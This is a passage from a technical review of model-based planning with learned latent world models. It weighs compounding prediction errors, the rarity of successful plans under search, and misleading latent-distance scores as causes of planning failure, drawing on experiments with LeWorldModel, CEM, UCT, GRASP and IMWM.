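Stronger evidence comes from training models to avoid the problem. The researchers added a penalty that applies whenever the changed actions match the recorded results better, on average, than the real actions do. With this penalty, LeWorldModel's planning success rose by 0.2 to 6 percentage points across six test settings. For a related model that also learns to infer actions from consecutive states, it rose by 1 to 14 points. The biggest gain, from 82.0 to 95.8 percent, was in a strict version of the two-room task. The plans also ended closer to their goals. The researchers repeated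 the planning with five random seeds but used the same trained models each time, so some of the smaller gains could come from differences between training runs.

In another test, they started from models trained on 5 percent of the data, carried out the misleading actions in the simulator and added the results to the training set. This improved planning more than adding the same number of random changes of the same size. The errors that a search would find therefore seem worth correcting first.

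The evidence on the other side comes from *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026), which compares the return the model predicted for each executed plan with the return a simulated robot then received. In both test tasks, the robot drives to one goal after another while avoiding hazards. One of the planners uses successive convexification, which replaces the model with a linear approximation around the current plan, finds the best plan under that approximation, and repeats. One might expect such a precise optimizer to exploit the model's errors more than sampling does.

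The combined planner, which started from a sampled plan, did not overpredict clearly more than the sampling planners did. Every planner's predictions were too high, by 2.05 to 2.19 with a planning horizon of 10 steps, 2.20 to 2.44 with 20, and 2.41 to 2.56 with 30. These errors are large, since the sampling planners and the combined planner earned only about 1.1 to 2.6 per episode at the two longer horizons. But the combined planner's excess was within the sampling planners' range at 10 and 20 steps and only 0.02 above it at 30, a difference that chance could easily explain.

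Younger attributes the shared optimism to the value function, an estimate of future reward that the planner adds at the end of each rollout. This function was deliberately fitted to the better actions in the data. The explanation is plausible, but there is no measurement of optimism for plans that weren't selected by search, so part of it could still come from exploitation that all the planners share. The optimism also grew with the horizon, but each horizon had its own model, so the growth may have nothing to do with planning.

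The same experiments gave mixed results when the sampling planners were given 128 times as many sequences, which should make exploitation worse. On the easier task, one planner's return rose from 0.87 to 1.15 with the extra search. CEM's return hardly changed, but the share of its episodes that ended in a hazard rose from 18 to 26 percent. The robot earned reward for every bit of progress towards a goal, so good plans were never rare. The false-positive calculation predicts little exploitation in such a task, and the result is weak evidence about tasks where only one plan in millions is right.

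### Planning less far ahead

If errors build up over a rollout, the simplest remedy is to make rollouts shorter. Nan Jiang, Alex Kulesza and colleagues argued for this in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015). When a model is learned from limited data, a planner may do better with a horizon shorter than the task's real one, which they explain as a way to avoid overfitting. A longer horizon lets the planner choose among more policies (rules that assign an action to each state), so it is more likely to pick one that suits only the accidents of the data.

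The best horizon may also differ from state to state. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) have the agent learn how much model error it would accumulate from each state and give less weight to horizons with more error. They tested this in a maze of four rooms, with a model that was perfect in three rooms and completely wrong in the fourth. A learner with a fixed horizon diverged because of the errors in the fourth room. The adaptive learner looked further ahead in the other three, and did better than both the fixed-horizon learner and one that used no model.

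In the 20-step task, planning only 5 steps ahead cuts the lemma's limit from 1.0 to 0.25, but no 5-step plan reaches the goal. The planner needs another way to choose which state to aim for after 5 steps, usually a value function. Xiao and colleagues add one at the end of every rollout, so their method is only as good as that estimate. Longer horizons can also have other benefits. In Younger's tests, every planner was safer when it planned 20 or 30 steps ahead than when it planned 10, again with a different model for each horizon.

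### Predicting several steps at once

Another remedy is to keep the long horizon but change how the model is trained. Benechehab and colleagues train a one-step model on its errors at several distances, with less weight on the more distant ones. On a task in which a cart swings up a pole, this improved long-range predictions significantly, especially with noisy observations. The weights matter, since training the model only on its error after two steps made its one-step predictions worse. Agents that learned from the improved models did at least as well as those that learned from ordinary ones, but not always better.

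Asadi and colleagues avoid feeding the model's predictions back into it. They learn a separate function for each distance h, which takes the current state and the next h actions and outputs the state after h steps. Every prediction then starts from a real observation. For a plan of H steps, the main term in their bound on the return error shrinks from H(H − 1)/2 to H − 1, or from 190 to 19 when H is 20. A smaller term still grows with the square of H.

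The experiments compared multi-step and one-step models on three standard control tasks, looking up to eight steps ahead. For estimating values, the multi-step model matched or beat the one-step model every time. It was also more useful for choosing actions, although any model helped mainly in the middle of training. Early on the models were too inaccurate, and later the agent's own value estimates were good enough without them. Eight steps is short, so these experiments don't show what would happen with much longer plans.

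A model of whole sequences is also more likely to be wrong about rare plans, because it cannot reuse what it learns about one action in every plan that contains it. Jiang constructs an extreme case for models that learn only to predict the rewards of recorded action sequences. At each step the agent goes left or right, and only the last move affects the reward, which is 1 for left and 0 for right. The model predicts the reward correctly for every sequence except the one that goes right every time, for which it predicts 100. With 20 steps and random moves, that sequence appears about once in a million episodes, so training will almost never reveal the error, but a thorough search would choose that sequence. A model that learned to predict each next state would avoid this error, because every real situation appears often in the data.

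The latent planners of 2026 use a single network for several distances. *Beyond the Next Step* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a variant of LeWorldModel to jump ahead by one to five model steps, or 5 to 25 time steps. Training begins with the shortest jumps and gradually adds longer ones. The planner can then cover its horizon with equal jumps, random ones, or long jumps followed by short ones. In the two-room task with a goal offset of 100, success rose from 36 to 68 percent.

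That figure is for the best of the planners in this setting, which makes the method look better than it is. The gain in the two-room task does not depend on which version is chosen, though, since all five beat the original model there, with 52 to 68 percent. The choice matters more in other tasks. In one where the agent pushes a T-shaped block, the original reached 8 percent of the goals at offset 100, and the new versions reached between 2 and 12 percent.

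It is less clear that reduced compounding error explains the gains, though Du and colleagues believe it does. Their planner always looks 25 time steps ahead, so a rollout with the original model contains five predictions whether the goal is 25 or 100 steps away. Success in the two-room task still fell from 88 percent at 25 steps to 36 percent at 100, and a longer chain of predictions cannot explain that fall. The time limit may explain part of it, because the agent had 50 steps to reach a goal that was 100 steps away in the recording. The new training also changed the encoder. In the block-pushing task, the block's angle was easier to read from the new latents, so some of the improvement may come from better distances between latents.

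Feng and colleagues isolate the predictor better by keeping LeWorldModel's encoder fixed. Their network takes the current latent state and a list of actions and predicts all the future latent states together. Later predictions can use the network's intermediate computations for earlier ones, but not the finished predictions. They compare this network with the original predictor and with Fast-LeWM, an existing variant that also predicts in parallel but computes each future state separately. With each predictor, they used CEM to plan 50 actions, which the agent then executed open-loop. The table gives the average squared error over the first ten predictions and the percentage of attempts that ended at the goal.

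| Task | LeWorldModel: error, success | Fast-LeWM: error, success | Parallel model: error, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a cube | 0.034, 29% | 0.027, 35% | 0.022, 39% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 0.097, 28% | 0.053, 29% | 0.049, 29% |
| Two rooms | 0.187, 50% | 0.111, 44% | 0.078, 55% |
| Reaching with an arm | 0.020, 64% | 0.056, 35% | 0.001, 97% |

The arm task fits the view that prediction errors are to blame very well. The other tasks fit it less well. For the T-shaped block, halving the error raised success by less than two points. In the two rooms, Fast-LeWM had a much smaller error than LeWorldModel and still reached the goal less often. (Its planner also scores candidates by a different rule, which may be the reason.)

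A good model did not guarantee success with another search method either. When Feng and colleagues replaced CEM with a gradient-based planner called GRASP, the parallel model ended at the goal in fewer than 1 percent of the arm attempts, down from 97 percent. The parallel model also makes planning faster, whatever the reason for its success. With CEM and a horizon of ten model steps, planning took 0.37 seconds on average, compared with 1.24 seconds for the original model.

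### Whether the size of the error matters

Jiang objects that compounding errors are not unique to learned models. For tasks without a fixed end, the simulation lemma replaces the number of steps with an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. A model's error grows in proportion to this horizon. Model-free methods, which learn values or policies directly, have the same problem, and the error bounds for popular ones often grow with the square of the effective horizon.

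Jiang suspects that models have a reputation for compounding errors because their single-step errors are of the wrong kind. The lemma requires predicted probabilities that are close to the true ones. Most neural models instead output one next state, and training minimizes its distance from the real one. Such a prediction can be close on average and still be impossible, like an image that no arrangement of objects could produce. If this is right, shorter rollouts only limit the damage, and changing what the model learns to predict at each step would be a better fix.

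The comparison with model-free learning is a good reply to the claim that models are uniquely fragile, but it is not a defence of any particular model. In the 20-step task, an error of 0.05 per step makes the lemma's limit useless, however badly other methods might do.

A different objection is that most errors are harmless. Wang, Fan and Huang tested this by adding noise to an exact model of their grid world. Each state is described by twelve numbers, six that matter to the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and six that do not, such as the position of a moving distraction. With noise only on the irrelevant numbers, the agent succeeded 97 percent of the time, the same as without noise. With nearly all the noise on the relevant numbers, it succeeded 37 percent of the time, although the total error was almost the same (0.152 against 0.151). Across 55 models, success had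 a rank correlation of −0.84 with error on the relevant numbers, but only −0.25 with total error.

Small errors on the relevant numbers did no harm either, because the planner rounds positions to the nearest cell. Larger errors did more harm when the planner looked four steps ahead than one, as one would expect if errors compound. Which numbers are relevant depends on the task. Noise on a colour signal was harmless until the researchers made that colour determine which of two goals was safe, and success then fell to 82 percent.

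The irrelevant errors were harmless partly because the planner was designed to use only the six relevant numbers. A latent planner compares entire latent states, so irrelevant errors can affect it. The measure also failed to predict success for learned models. Among seven of them, the one with the smallest relevant error reached the goal 4 percent of the time. It had learned nothing about the irrelevant numbers, and its rollouts drifted away from its training data. The best model, which reached the goal 79 percent of the time, had trained with extra weight on the rare moments when the agent picks up the key or opens the door.

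According to these results, model errors still cause many failures, but average accuracy is a poor way to find the errors responsible. The results also cannot explain failures in which the model has no errors, such as UCT's 100 failed trials on a Blocksworld problem with exact rules.

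## The view that successful plans are too rare to find

A simpler explanation for UCT's failures in Blocksworld is that the search never simulated a plan that works. Even a perfect model can score only the plans that the search proposes.

### How many plans a search must try

Suppose a randomly drawn plan works with probability p. If a search draws n plans independently, the chance that none of them works is (1 − p)^n. For a 95 percent chance of at least one success, this has to fall to 0.05, which gives

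n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation holds when p is small, because ln(1 − p) is then close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3.

In the invented task with five options per step and one right sequence, p is 1/5^T. The table shows how many plans the search needs, and how often 9,000 uniformly drawn plans would include the right one. (LeWorldModel's largest CEM search simulates 9,000 plans.)

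| Steps (T) | Plans needed for a 95% chance | Chance that 9,000 plans include the right one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9,400 | 94% |
| 6 | 47,000 | 44% |
| 7 | 230,000 | 11% |
| 8 | 1.2 million | 2.3% |
| 10 | 29 million | 0.09% |

A search that nearly always succeeds at 5 steps nearly always fails at 8. More computing power helps little, because each additional step requires trying five times as many plans. If the planner samples outcomes, as UCT does, the number of plans it must try at 10 steps rises from 29 million to about 49 million.

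The difficulty depends on how many options are right at each step, as well as on the plan's length. If two of the five options were right at every step, about 29,000 random plans would be enough at 10 steps, a thousandth of the number in the table.

### When CEM does better than random sampling

CEM can need far fewer plans than this, but only if the scores of failing plans contain useful information about where to sample next.

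Suppose the score counts how many of a plan's ten actions are right. Random plans average two right actions, and the best 30 of 300 average about 4.4. After one round, CEM would raise the probability of the right option at a typical step from 0.20 to about 0.44. A plan in the next batch would be over a thousand times more likely to be entirely right, and the search would find the right plan within a few rounds.

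If the score is the probability of reaching the goal, and the model predicts it perfectly, the right plan scores 0.60 and every other plan scores zero, including plans with nine right actions. A batch of 300 will almost certainly contain only zeros, so the choice of 30 elites is arbitrary. Fitting CEM's probabilities to arbitrary elites makes those probabilities drift at random and become more uneven. On average the right plan is no more likely than before, but later batches contain more repeats, so CEM does slightly worse than independent random sampling.

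Gao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *IMWM*, prove a similar result for continuous actions. In their example a plan is a list of m numbers between 0 and 1, and it succeeds if it lies within a distance ε of a hidden target. All failing plans have the same cost. Until the first success, every simulation returns that same cost, so the planner might as well have fixed its list of plans in advance. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance that the planner ever hits it with n simulations and one final choice is at most

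(n + 1) · c_m · ε^m,

where c_m is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in m dimensions. With 9,000 simulations and ε = 0.3, the limit is 14 percent for plans of 10 numbers and about 8 in a billion for plans of 20.

This limit applies to any planner that learns about plans only from their scores, however accurate its model, but only when all failing plans score the same. The latent planners of 2026 score plans by distance to the goal, which varies among failing plans. The proof therefore shows that a perfect model is not always enough, but experiments are needed to show whether these planners fail because successful plans are too rare to find.

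### The worst cases of tree search

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002) prove in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* that sparse sampling can get as close as one likes to the best possible value, however many states the world has. A small sample represents the possible next states poorly, but it estimates their average value well, and planning requires only that average.

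But the computation still grows exponentially with the horizon H, and the guarantee requires an enormous tree. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount of 0.9, for example, no value can exceed 10. To come within 1 of the best value, the formulas require a horizon of 79 steps and about 57 billion samples per action, or more than 10^900 simulated steps in total. Practical versions use much smaller trees, without the guarantee.

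Kearns and colleagues also prove that no planner with only a simulator can avoid exponential growth in every problem. Their proof uses a tree with two actions at each state and a reward at one randomly chosen leaf. The simulator is exact, but nothing along the way indicates where the reward is, so a planner has to try half of the 2^H leaves on average, which is about half a million when H is 20 steps.

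In that tree, every sequence of actions leads to a different state, but in many tasks different sequences lead to the same state. In a maze with 100 cells there are 4^50 sequences of 50 moves, but a planner that merges identical states at each depth has at most 5,000 states to consider. Kearns and colleagues recommend such merging, and it makes even a single successful path easy to find. It doesn't help CEM and PRADA, which compare whole action sequences, and it rarely applies in a latent model, which will seldom predict exactly the same list of numbers twice. Counting plans can thus greatly exaggerate how hard a task is, but it is a fair measure for planners that can't merge states.

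Partial knowledge of values may not help either. Suppose the planner knows d features of each state and action, and the best achievable value is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. In *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) construct problems of this kind in which the number of simulator calls the planner needs grows exponentially with d or with the horizon, whichever is smaller. Their construction requires random rewards. They cite an earlier result that, in deterministic problems, a planner can learn from repeated episodes with at most d suboptimal choices.

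Decoy rewards are a worse problem for UCT, as Coquelin and Munos showed in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (2007). In their example, the agent can stop at any of D steps and collect a reward, or continue. With D = 10, stopping at the first step gives a reward of 0.9, stopping at the second gives 0.8, and so on. Only continuing to the end gives 1. UCT tries stopping first and gets 0.9. Each time it continues, it soon tries stopping again and gets less, so it stops at the first step in nearly all its episodes.

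UCT does reach the end eventually, but the number of episodes grows like a tower of exponentials, exp(exp(…)), whose height increases with D. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an oversight in the proof and extended it to the search rule in AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go. By their formula, a variant of UCT that explores more needs at least 2^1024 episodes when D is 32, while trying every sequence of two actions takes 2^32, or about 4 billion. (Their paper gives the figure of 2^1024 for a depth of 25, but the formula reaches it only at 32.)

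These are worst cases, and a deterministic search that never repeats a finished branch avoids them. But decoys can also do harm at moderate depths. In a simulation from *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs* (2021), UCT began to choose the first decoys when the tree was 10 steps deep.

**Traps in games.** A chess player falls into a trap by making a move that lets the opponent force a win within a few moves. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) found that such traps are surprisingly common in chess, even in grandmaster games, but unlikely in Go. Minimax, which checks every reply to a fixed depth, recognised the traps in chess, but UCT did not. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012), by the same researchers, found at least one milder trap, in which a player loses a large advantage, in 26 of 50 grandmaster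 games. UCT with a good chess evaluation and 50,000 iterations was only about as strong as a two-level minimax search.

UCT averages over episodes, so a single strong reply among many weak ones barely changes its estimates at first. Ramanujan and colleagues found that the time UCT needs grows exponentially with the depth of the critical choices. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) reports that, in a family of synthetic games, more search can even lead UCT to worse decisions. This evidence applies only partly to a robot planning alone, because Ramanujan and colleagues attribute some of the exponential growth to the opponent, who keeps switching replies and stops the search from settling on one line of play.

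### Planning with exact dynamics

Gao and colleagues ran the most direct test of the search explanation in a latent planner. They replaced LeWorldModel's predictor with the real simulator, so every rollout was exact, and kept its encoder, its score and its CEM search of 300 plans in each of 30 rounds. If prediction errors had caused the failures, success should have risen to nearly 100 percent.

They ran 600 episodes of the two-room task and 600 of OGBench-Cube, in which a robot moves a block to a target. Exact dynamics did not help in the two-room task, where success went from 87.7 to 85.5 percent, a difference that chance could explain. In the cube task, success rose from 66.2 to 76.8 percent with exact dynamics, which eliminated less than a third of the failures.

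Gao and colleagues also used the simulator to check whether any of the 300 candidates at each planning attempt reached the goal. This candidate coverage was 77.0 percent for the cube and 85.2 percent for the two rooms. No candidate succeeded at either of two planning attempts in 127 of the 139 failed cube episodes and 86 of the 87 failed two-room episodes. When there was a successful candidate, the score ranked one first in 95.6 percent of cube attempts and 99.6 percent of two-room attempts. They conclude that the planner's problem is finding good plans, not ranking them.

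The ranking figures are weaker evidence than they seem. When the 300 candidates included any successes, about 93 to 95 percent of the candidates succeeded. Picking one of them at random would therefore have worked almost as well on the cube as using the score. Such a high share also suggests that the candidates came from a late round, after CEM had narrowed its search. If so, earlier rounds could have contained successful plans that the score rejected, and the score would be partly responsible for the failures.

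Simulating more plans by adding rounds made little difference. Gao and colleagues doubled the number of rounds from 30 to 60 in one setting of each task, with 50 episodes per setting. The ordinary planner's success rate went from 66 to 68 percent on the cube task and stayed at 90 percent on the two-room task. This would be expected if CEM had already settled in the wrong region, since further rounds would sample similar plans. A larger first batch would directly test whether the search started with too few plans, but Gao and colleagues kept the batch at 300.

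Starting the search from a recorded plan helped more than using exact dynamics. Gao and colleagues built a bank of 3,000 recorded action sequences, each stored with its start and goal. For a new problem, the planner retrieves the sequence whose start and goal look most similar and centres CEM's first batch on it instead of on zero. Everything else, including the learned predictor and the score, can stay the same.

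IMWM adds two more components. The first is a network that learns from the recordings to estimate how well an action sequence fits a given start and goal. The planner adds this estimate, called "intuition", to the usual score. The second is a rule that determines for each setting whether to use retrieval and how much weight to give the intuition. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | Ordinary planner | Exact dynamics | Ordinary planner with retrieval | Full IMWM |
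|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 87.7 | 85.5 | 98.2 | 99.2 |
| Moving a cube | 66.2 | 76.8 | 88.3 | 94.7 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 89.8 | – | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Reaching with an arm | 83.2 | – | 64.8 | 83.8 |

(There is no valid exact-dynamics result for the T-shaped block, because the simulator could not restore contacts between objects properly. The arm was not part of that comparison.)

On the cube, planning with the imperfect predictor and a retrieved start beat planning with exact dynamics and no retrieved start by more than 11 points, using the same score. Working plans evidently existed, and the planner could select many of them once it started nearby. The failures that the retrieved start prevented are search errors in Yin and colleagues' sense. This is better evidence for the search explanation than the ranking figures are. The score may still be partly at fault, because a good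 starting point can also keep the search away from plans that the score overrates.

Retrieval seriously hurt performance on the arm task. IMWM's rule compares the intuition score of the retrieved sequence with the 95th percentile of scores for random sequences. On the arm task the two were about equal, so the rule turns retrieval off and the full method avoids this loss. Gao and colleagues chose the rule's thresholds to turn retrieval on or off as intended for each task, using some of the same settings as in the final evaluation, so the rule may work less well on new tasks.

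### Searching over states instead of actions

A planner can also search over states, not just actions. If the only way into the next room is through a door, it may be easier to find the doorway than the sequence of pushes that leads there. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* introduced GRASP (Gradient Relaxed Stochastic Planner) in February 2026. GRASP optimises the intermediate states together with the actions. It begins with states spaced along a straight line from start to goal, plus some noise. At this stage the states need not follow from one another, and the line may go through a wall.

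GRASP then repeatedly adjusts the states s and actions a to reduce

Σ ‖F(s_t, a_t) − s_{t+1}‖² + γ · Σ ‖F(s_t, a_t) − g‖²,

where F is the model and g the goal. The first sum measures how far each state is from what the model predicts, given the state and action before it. The second draws every predicted state towards the goal, with a weight γ that in this formula has nothing to do with discounting. Because each term needs only one prediction, the planner can compute all of them in parallel instead of step by step. After each adjustment it adds random noise to the states, which can shake a path loose from the wall.

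Tiny changes to a neural network's input can make its predictions wrong. If GRASP adjusted each state to improve the next prediction, it could find a state almost identical to the original from which the model wrongly predicts immediate success. It therefore moves each state only towards the model's prediction from the previous state. Every 100 adjustments, it also rolls the actions out from the real starting state and improves them by ordinary gradient-based planning.

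The table compares GRASP with CEM, ordinary gradient-based planning and LatCo, an older planner that also optimises intermediate states. Each entry is based on 500 open-loop trials of pushing the T-shaped block.

| Planning horizon | CEM | Gradient-based | LatCo | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100.0% | 99.2% | 67.4% | 100.0% |
| 20 | 96.0% | 88.4% | 55.2% | 89.2% |
| 30 | 76.0% | 69.0% | 35.4% | 75.2% |
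| 40 | 61.4% | 51.0% | 15.0% | 59.0% |
| 50 | 30.2% | 37.6% | 4.2% | 43.4% |
| 60 | 7.2% | 16.4% | 2.0% | 26.2% |
| 70 | 7.8% | 12.0% | 0.0% | 16.0% |
| 80 | 2.8% | 6.4% | 0.0% | 10.4% |

GRASP had no advantage in success rate up to 40 steps, and CEM was clearly better at 20. GRASP also had no advantage in two navigation tasks at 10 to 30 steps, where CEM succeeded in at least 98 percent of trials and GRASP in 92 to 100 percent. But GRASP was often faster. At 40 steps, its successful searches took a median of 8.5 seconds, compared with 35.3 for CEM. From 50 steps on, GRASP also succeeded more often than CEM, although it still failed about 90 percent of the time at 80 steps.

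In these figures, a plan succeeds if it reaches the goal in the learned model. They therefore do not measure how often a real block would reach its target, but they make the comparison a cleaner test of search, because a plan that works in the model is not counted as a failure for missing the target in reality. Errors in the model could still leave a problem with no successful plan, but at 60 steps at least 26.2 percent of the problems were solvable in the model, because GRASP found plans for that many. CEM solved 7.2 percent.

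It is less clear which part of GRASP accounts for its success. At 40 steps, the success rate fell from 59.0 to 1.6 percent without the periodic rollouts, and to 46.6 percent when the planner used the unreliable part of the calculation. Removing the noise lowered it only to 54.8 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. There is no such comparison at the longer horizons, where exploration should matter more.

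### Whether a learned proposal only moves the problem

A learned proposal is any method that uses past experience to suggest promising actions, such as IMWM's retrieval. One objection is that it leaves the problem of finding rare plans to whoever collects the data. Gao and colleagues' proofs about retrieval assume that the bank contains a sequence close to a working one, and that the lookup finds it. If a skilled operator made the recordings, the operator has already found the rare plans. Random recordings would seldom help, since in the invented task only one in 9.8 million would contain the right 10 steps. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs successful demonstrations and cannot learn its intuition from interaction alone.

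The reply is that a proposal only has to make the right plan less rare. If a proposal picks the right option half the time at each step instead of a fifth of the time, the search needs about 3,100 plans at 10 steps instead of 29 million. If it is right 80 percent of the time at each step, 260 plans are enough at 20 steps. A single plan drawn from that proposal would be right only 1.2 percent of the time, so the model and the search still have to pick out the right plan from the candidates.

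A similar relation holds for Levin tree search, which is guided by a policy. The upper limit on its search effort is inversely proportional to the probability that the policy gives to the path to the solution. For the chain of decoy rewards, *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) puts this limit at 2^(D+1) − 1 if the policy gives both actions equal probability. The limit grows exponentially with D but is far smaller than the number of episodes that UCT needs.

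A world model also needs informative recordings, so the data requirement is not entirely new. The model trained on few examples of a key being picked up could not plan with the key, whatever plans the search proposed. Recordings of successful behaviour can meet both needs.

The reply is convincing for moderate horizons, but the proposal has to improve as plans get longer. If it picks the right option with probability q at each of T steps, the search needs about 3/q^T plans. For 9,000 plans to be enough, q must be at least 0.67 at 20 steps, 0.85 at 50 and 0.92 at 100. Without a proposal that good, the planner has to reduce T, for instance by choosing among macro-actions that each cover many steps.

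## The view that the planner's score misleads it

A misleading score can steer CEM away from every plan that works, long before the planner picks a final one. The score could therefore have caused the lack of successful candidates that Gao and colleagues attributed to the search.

### Why latent distance need not measure progress

A latent planner usually scores a plan by ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖², the squared distance from the predicted final latent to the goal's latent. When some plans can reach the goal within the planning horizon, the score only has to distinguish them from plans that don't. When the goal is too far away for any plan to reach, the score has to be lowest for the plan that leaves the fewest steps to go.

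LeWorldModel's training does nothing to ensure this. One part makes each latent easy to predict from the previous ones, and the other keeps the latents spread out so that the encoder cannot give every image the same numbers. Neither part uses the number of steps between distant states.

Suppose a wall separates two rooms, with the dot and its goal on opposite sides, each 5 units from the wall, and the only door is 60 units along it. The straight-line distance to the goal is 10 units, but the shortest route is about 120. A plan that follows this route leaves the dot farther from the goal in a straight line than when it started, unless the plan covers at least 110 of the 120 units. If a planner minimises straight-line distance and its plans are shorter than that, it will push the dot against the wall, however good its model is and however many plans it tries.

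Latent distance can be a worse guide than straight-line distance, because a latent describes more than position. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a linear formula could recover the dot's position from LeWorldModel's latents almost perfectly. But the directions in latent space that carry position contributed only 0.5 to 0.7 percent of the squared distance to the goal. Position needs two of the 192 directions, so it would contribute only about 1 percent even if all directions contributed equally. If a plan halves the dot's distance from the goal, the position part falls by three quarters, but the whole score falls by only about 0.45 percent. A slightly larger increase from the other 190 directions can hide that improvement.

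In the same tests, planning with the full latent distance reached 1.7 percent of the goals, as did planning with everything except the position part. Planning with the position part alone reached 90.8 percent. A larger search, with 1,000 plans in each of 20 rounds, raised the success rate with the full distance to only 2.5 percent.

### Two studies of the two-room task

In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) rebuilt LeWorldModel from its published code and retrained it on the two-room task. The August 2026 study compares two of these checkpoints (saved copies of a trained model) with the one that Maes and colleagues released. The one-step error is measured relative to the error of assuming that nothing moves, so a model with an error of 1 is no better than that assumption.

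| Checkpoint | One-step error | Success at offset 25 | Success at offset 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's early version | 0.829 | 78% | 80% |
| Released by Maes and colleagues | 0.410 | 84% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 26% |

Each success rate covers 50 attempts, with a limit of 50 steps at offset 25 and 150 steps at offset 100. More accurate models did better on the near goals, but the least accurate model did much better than the other two on the far goals. The other two tended to travel too far. When they had only 50 steps to reach the far goals, they ended 117 and 123 units away on average, while random actions ended 111 units away.

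Accuracy itself may have done no harm, because the checkpoints also differ in other ways. The least accurate one sees a single frame at a time and the others see three. Singh names this as a possible explanation. A fourth checkpoint counts against it, since it reached 66 percent of the far goals and, according to the reproduction, also sees three frames. (The follow-up study lists it with one.)

The far goals are also unusual. Recordings last at most 101 frames, so goals at an offset of 100 come only from recordings in which the program that collected the data ran out of time. The program reached its own target in only 1.5 percent of these recordings. The goals are still reachable, since a hand-written route finder that knew the true positions reached all 220 goals of this kind in a related test.

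Singh's follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (August 2026), looks for the cause by examining the checkpoint with the lowest error. After 25 time steps, which is as far ahead as the planner looks, the checkpoint's prediction error was 9 percent of the error from assuming no movement. After 75 steps, it was 19 percent. These figures may slightly understate the error during planning, because the model received the recorded actions in full, whereas the planner has to hold each action for five steps. But they show no loss of accuracy large enough to explain a fall from 94 to 26 percent.

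Latent distance held up much worse. Singh encoded images of the dot at recorded positions and compared 7,140 pairs:

| True distance (arena units) | Mean latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 120–150 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

Latent distance to the goal nearly stops rising when a position is about 80 units away, and it falls slightly beyond 120. A position 200 units from the goal therefore gets a slightly better score, on average, than one 90 units away. The fall is only about 3 percent, so the flat stretch probably harms planning more. The planner's results follow the same pattern. It reached every goal that started less than 60 units away, 37 percent of those between 60 and 100 units, and 6 percent of those between 100 and 140.

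Singh then replaced the score but kept the same model and search. One replacement uses a linear formula to read the dot's position from the latent, with an average error of 1.7 units, and measures the straight-line distance to the goal's position. The other is a small neural network that takes two latents and estimates how many steps separate them. It learns from pairs of frames in the same recording, so it needs no information about positions.

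| Checkpoint and offset | Latent distance | Position-based score | Estimated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's, offset 25 | 94% | 92% | 98% |
| Singh's, offset 100 | 26% | 88% | 98% |
| Maes and colleagues', offset 100 | 14% | 70% | 34% |

The rise from 26 to 98 percent is the best single piece of evidence against the score. For this checkpoint, the predictions and the amount of search were evidently good enough to reach almost every far goal. Extra time does not explain the rise. With a limit of 50 steps instead of 150, the planner still reached 92 percent of the far goals using the step estimate, compared with 20 percent using latent distance.

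Singh argues that the step estimate beats the position-based score because it accounts for the wall. For pairs of positions at the same straight-line distance, the estimate was 24 percent higher when the wall lay between them, while latent distance was 4 percent lower. The explanation is sensible, but the success rates of 98 and 88 percent differ by only five attempts out of 50, which could be chance. Most of the improvement came from the position-based score, which ignores the wall.

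### Why the step estimate failed on the released checkpoint

On the checkpoint released by Maes and colleagues, the planner reached 34 percent of the far goals with the step estimate, about half as many as with the position-based score. Singh attributes this to the estimate being trained on latents of real images but used on latents that the model predicts. On Singh's checkpoint, the real and predicted latents are similar, and the estimate's average error rose by 3 percent on predicted ones. On the released checkpoint, which predicts less accurately, it rose by 74 percent, from 10.4 to 18.0 steps. A neural network can make large errors on inputs unlike its training data, while a linear formula's errors usually grow more gradually.

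This explanation seems incomplete, because the estimate's average error cannot be the whole problem. The 34 percent result came after Singh had also trained the estimate on predicted latents, which cut its error on them to 8.2 steps. The error was higher, at 12.9 steps, on the checkpoint where planning succeeded 98 percent of the time. CEM may be finding the rare predicted latents for which the estimate is far too low. The extra training used predictions from recorded actions, so it would not have corrected those errors.

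The two studies cover one simple environment, with one training run per checkpoint and one independent author. An earlier result of Singh's shows how misleading a single checkpoint can be. In a preregistered experiment, the early checkpoint reached 79 percent of goals in the same room but only 40 percent of equally distant goals across the wall. Correcting the scale of the actions changed these figures to 75 and 62 percent. With the corrected checkpoint they were 15 and 21 percent, so the disadvantage for goals across the wall had disappeared, although success rates this low could hide a real difference.

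Latent distance can also reflect the wall between the rooms. In one early encoder, Singh found that positions in different rooms were 1.79 times as far apart in latent space as equally distant positions in the same room.

### Learning the number of steps from recordings

Li and colleagues trained a similar step estimator, which they call a trajectory reachability model, and tested it with LeWorldModel from three training runs. In the two-room task with distant goals, success rose from 7.0 to 96.7 percent, and from 32.7 to 84.0 percent with PLDM, the latent world model of Sobal and colleagues. When Li and colleagues shuffled the step counts in the training data, success fell to zero, so the extra network does not help without correct step counts.

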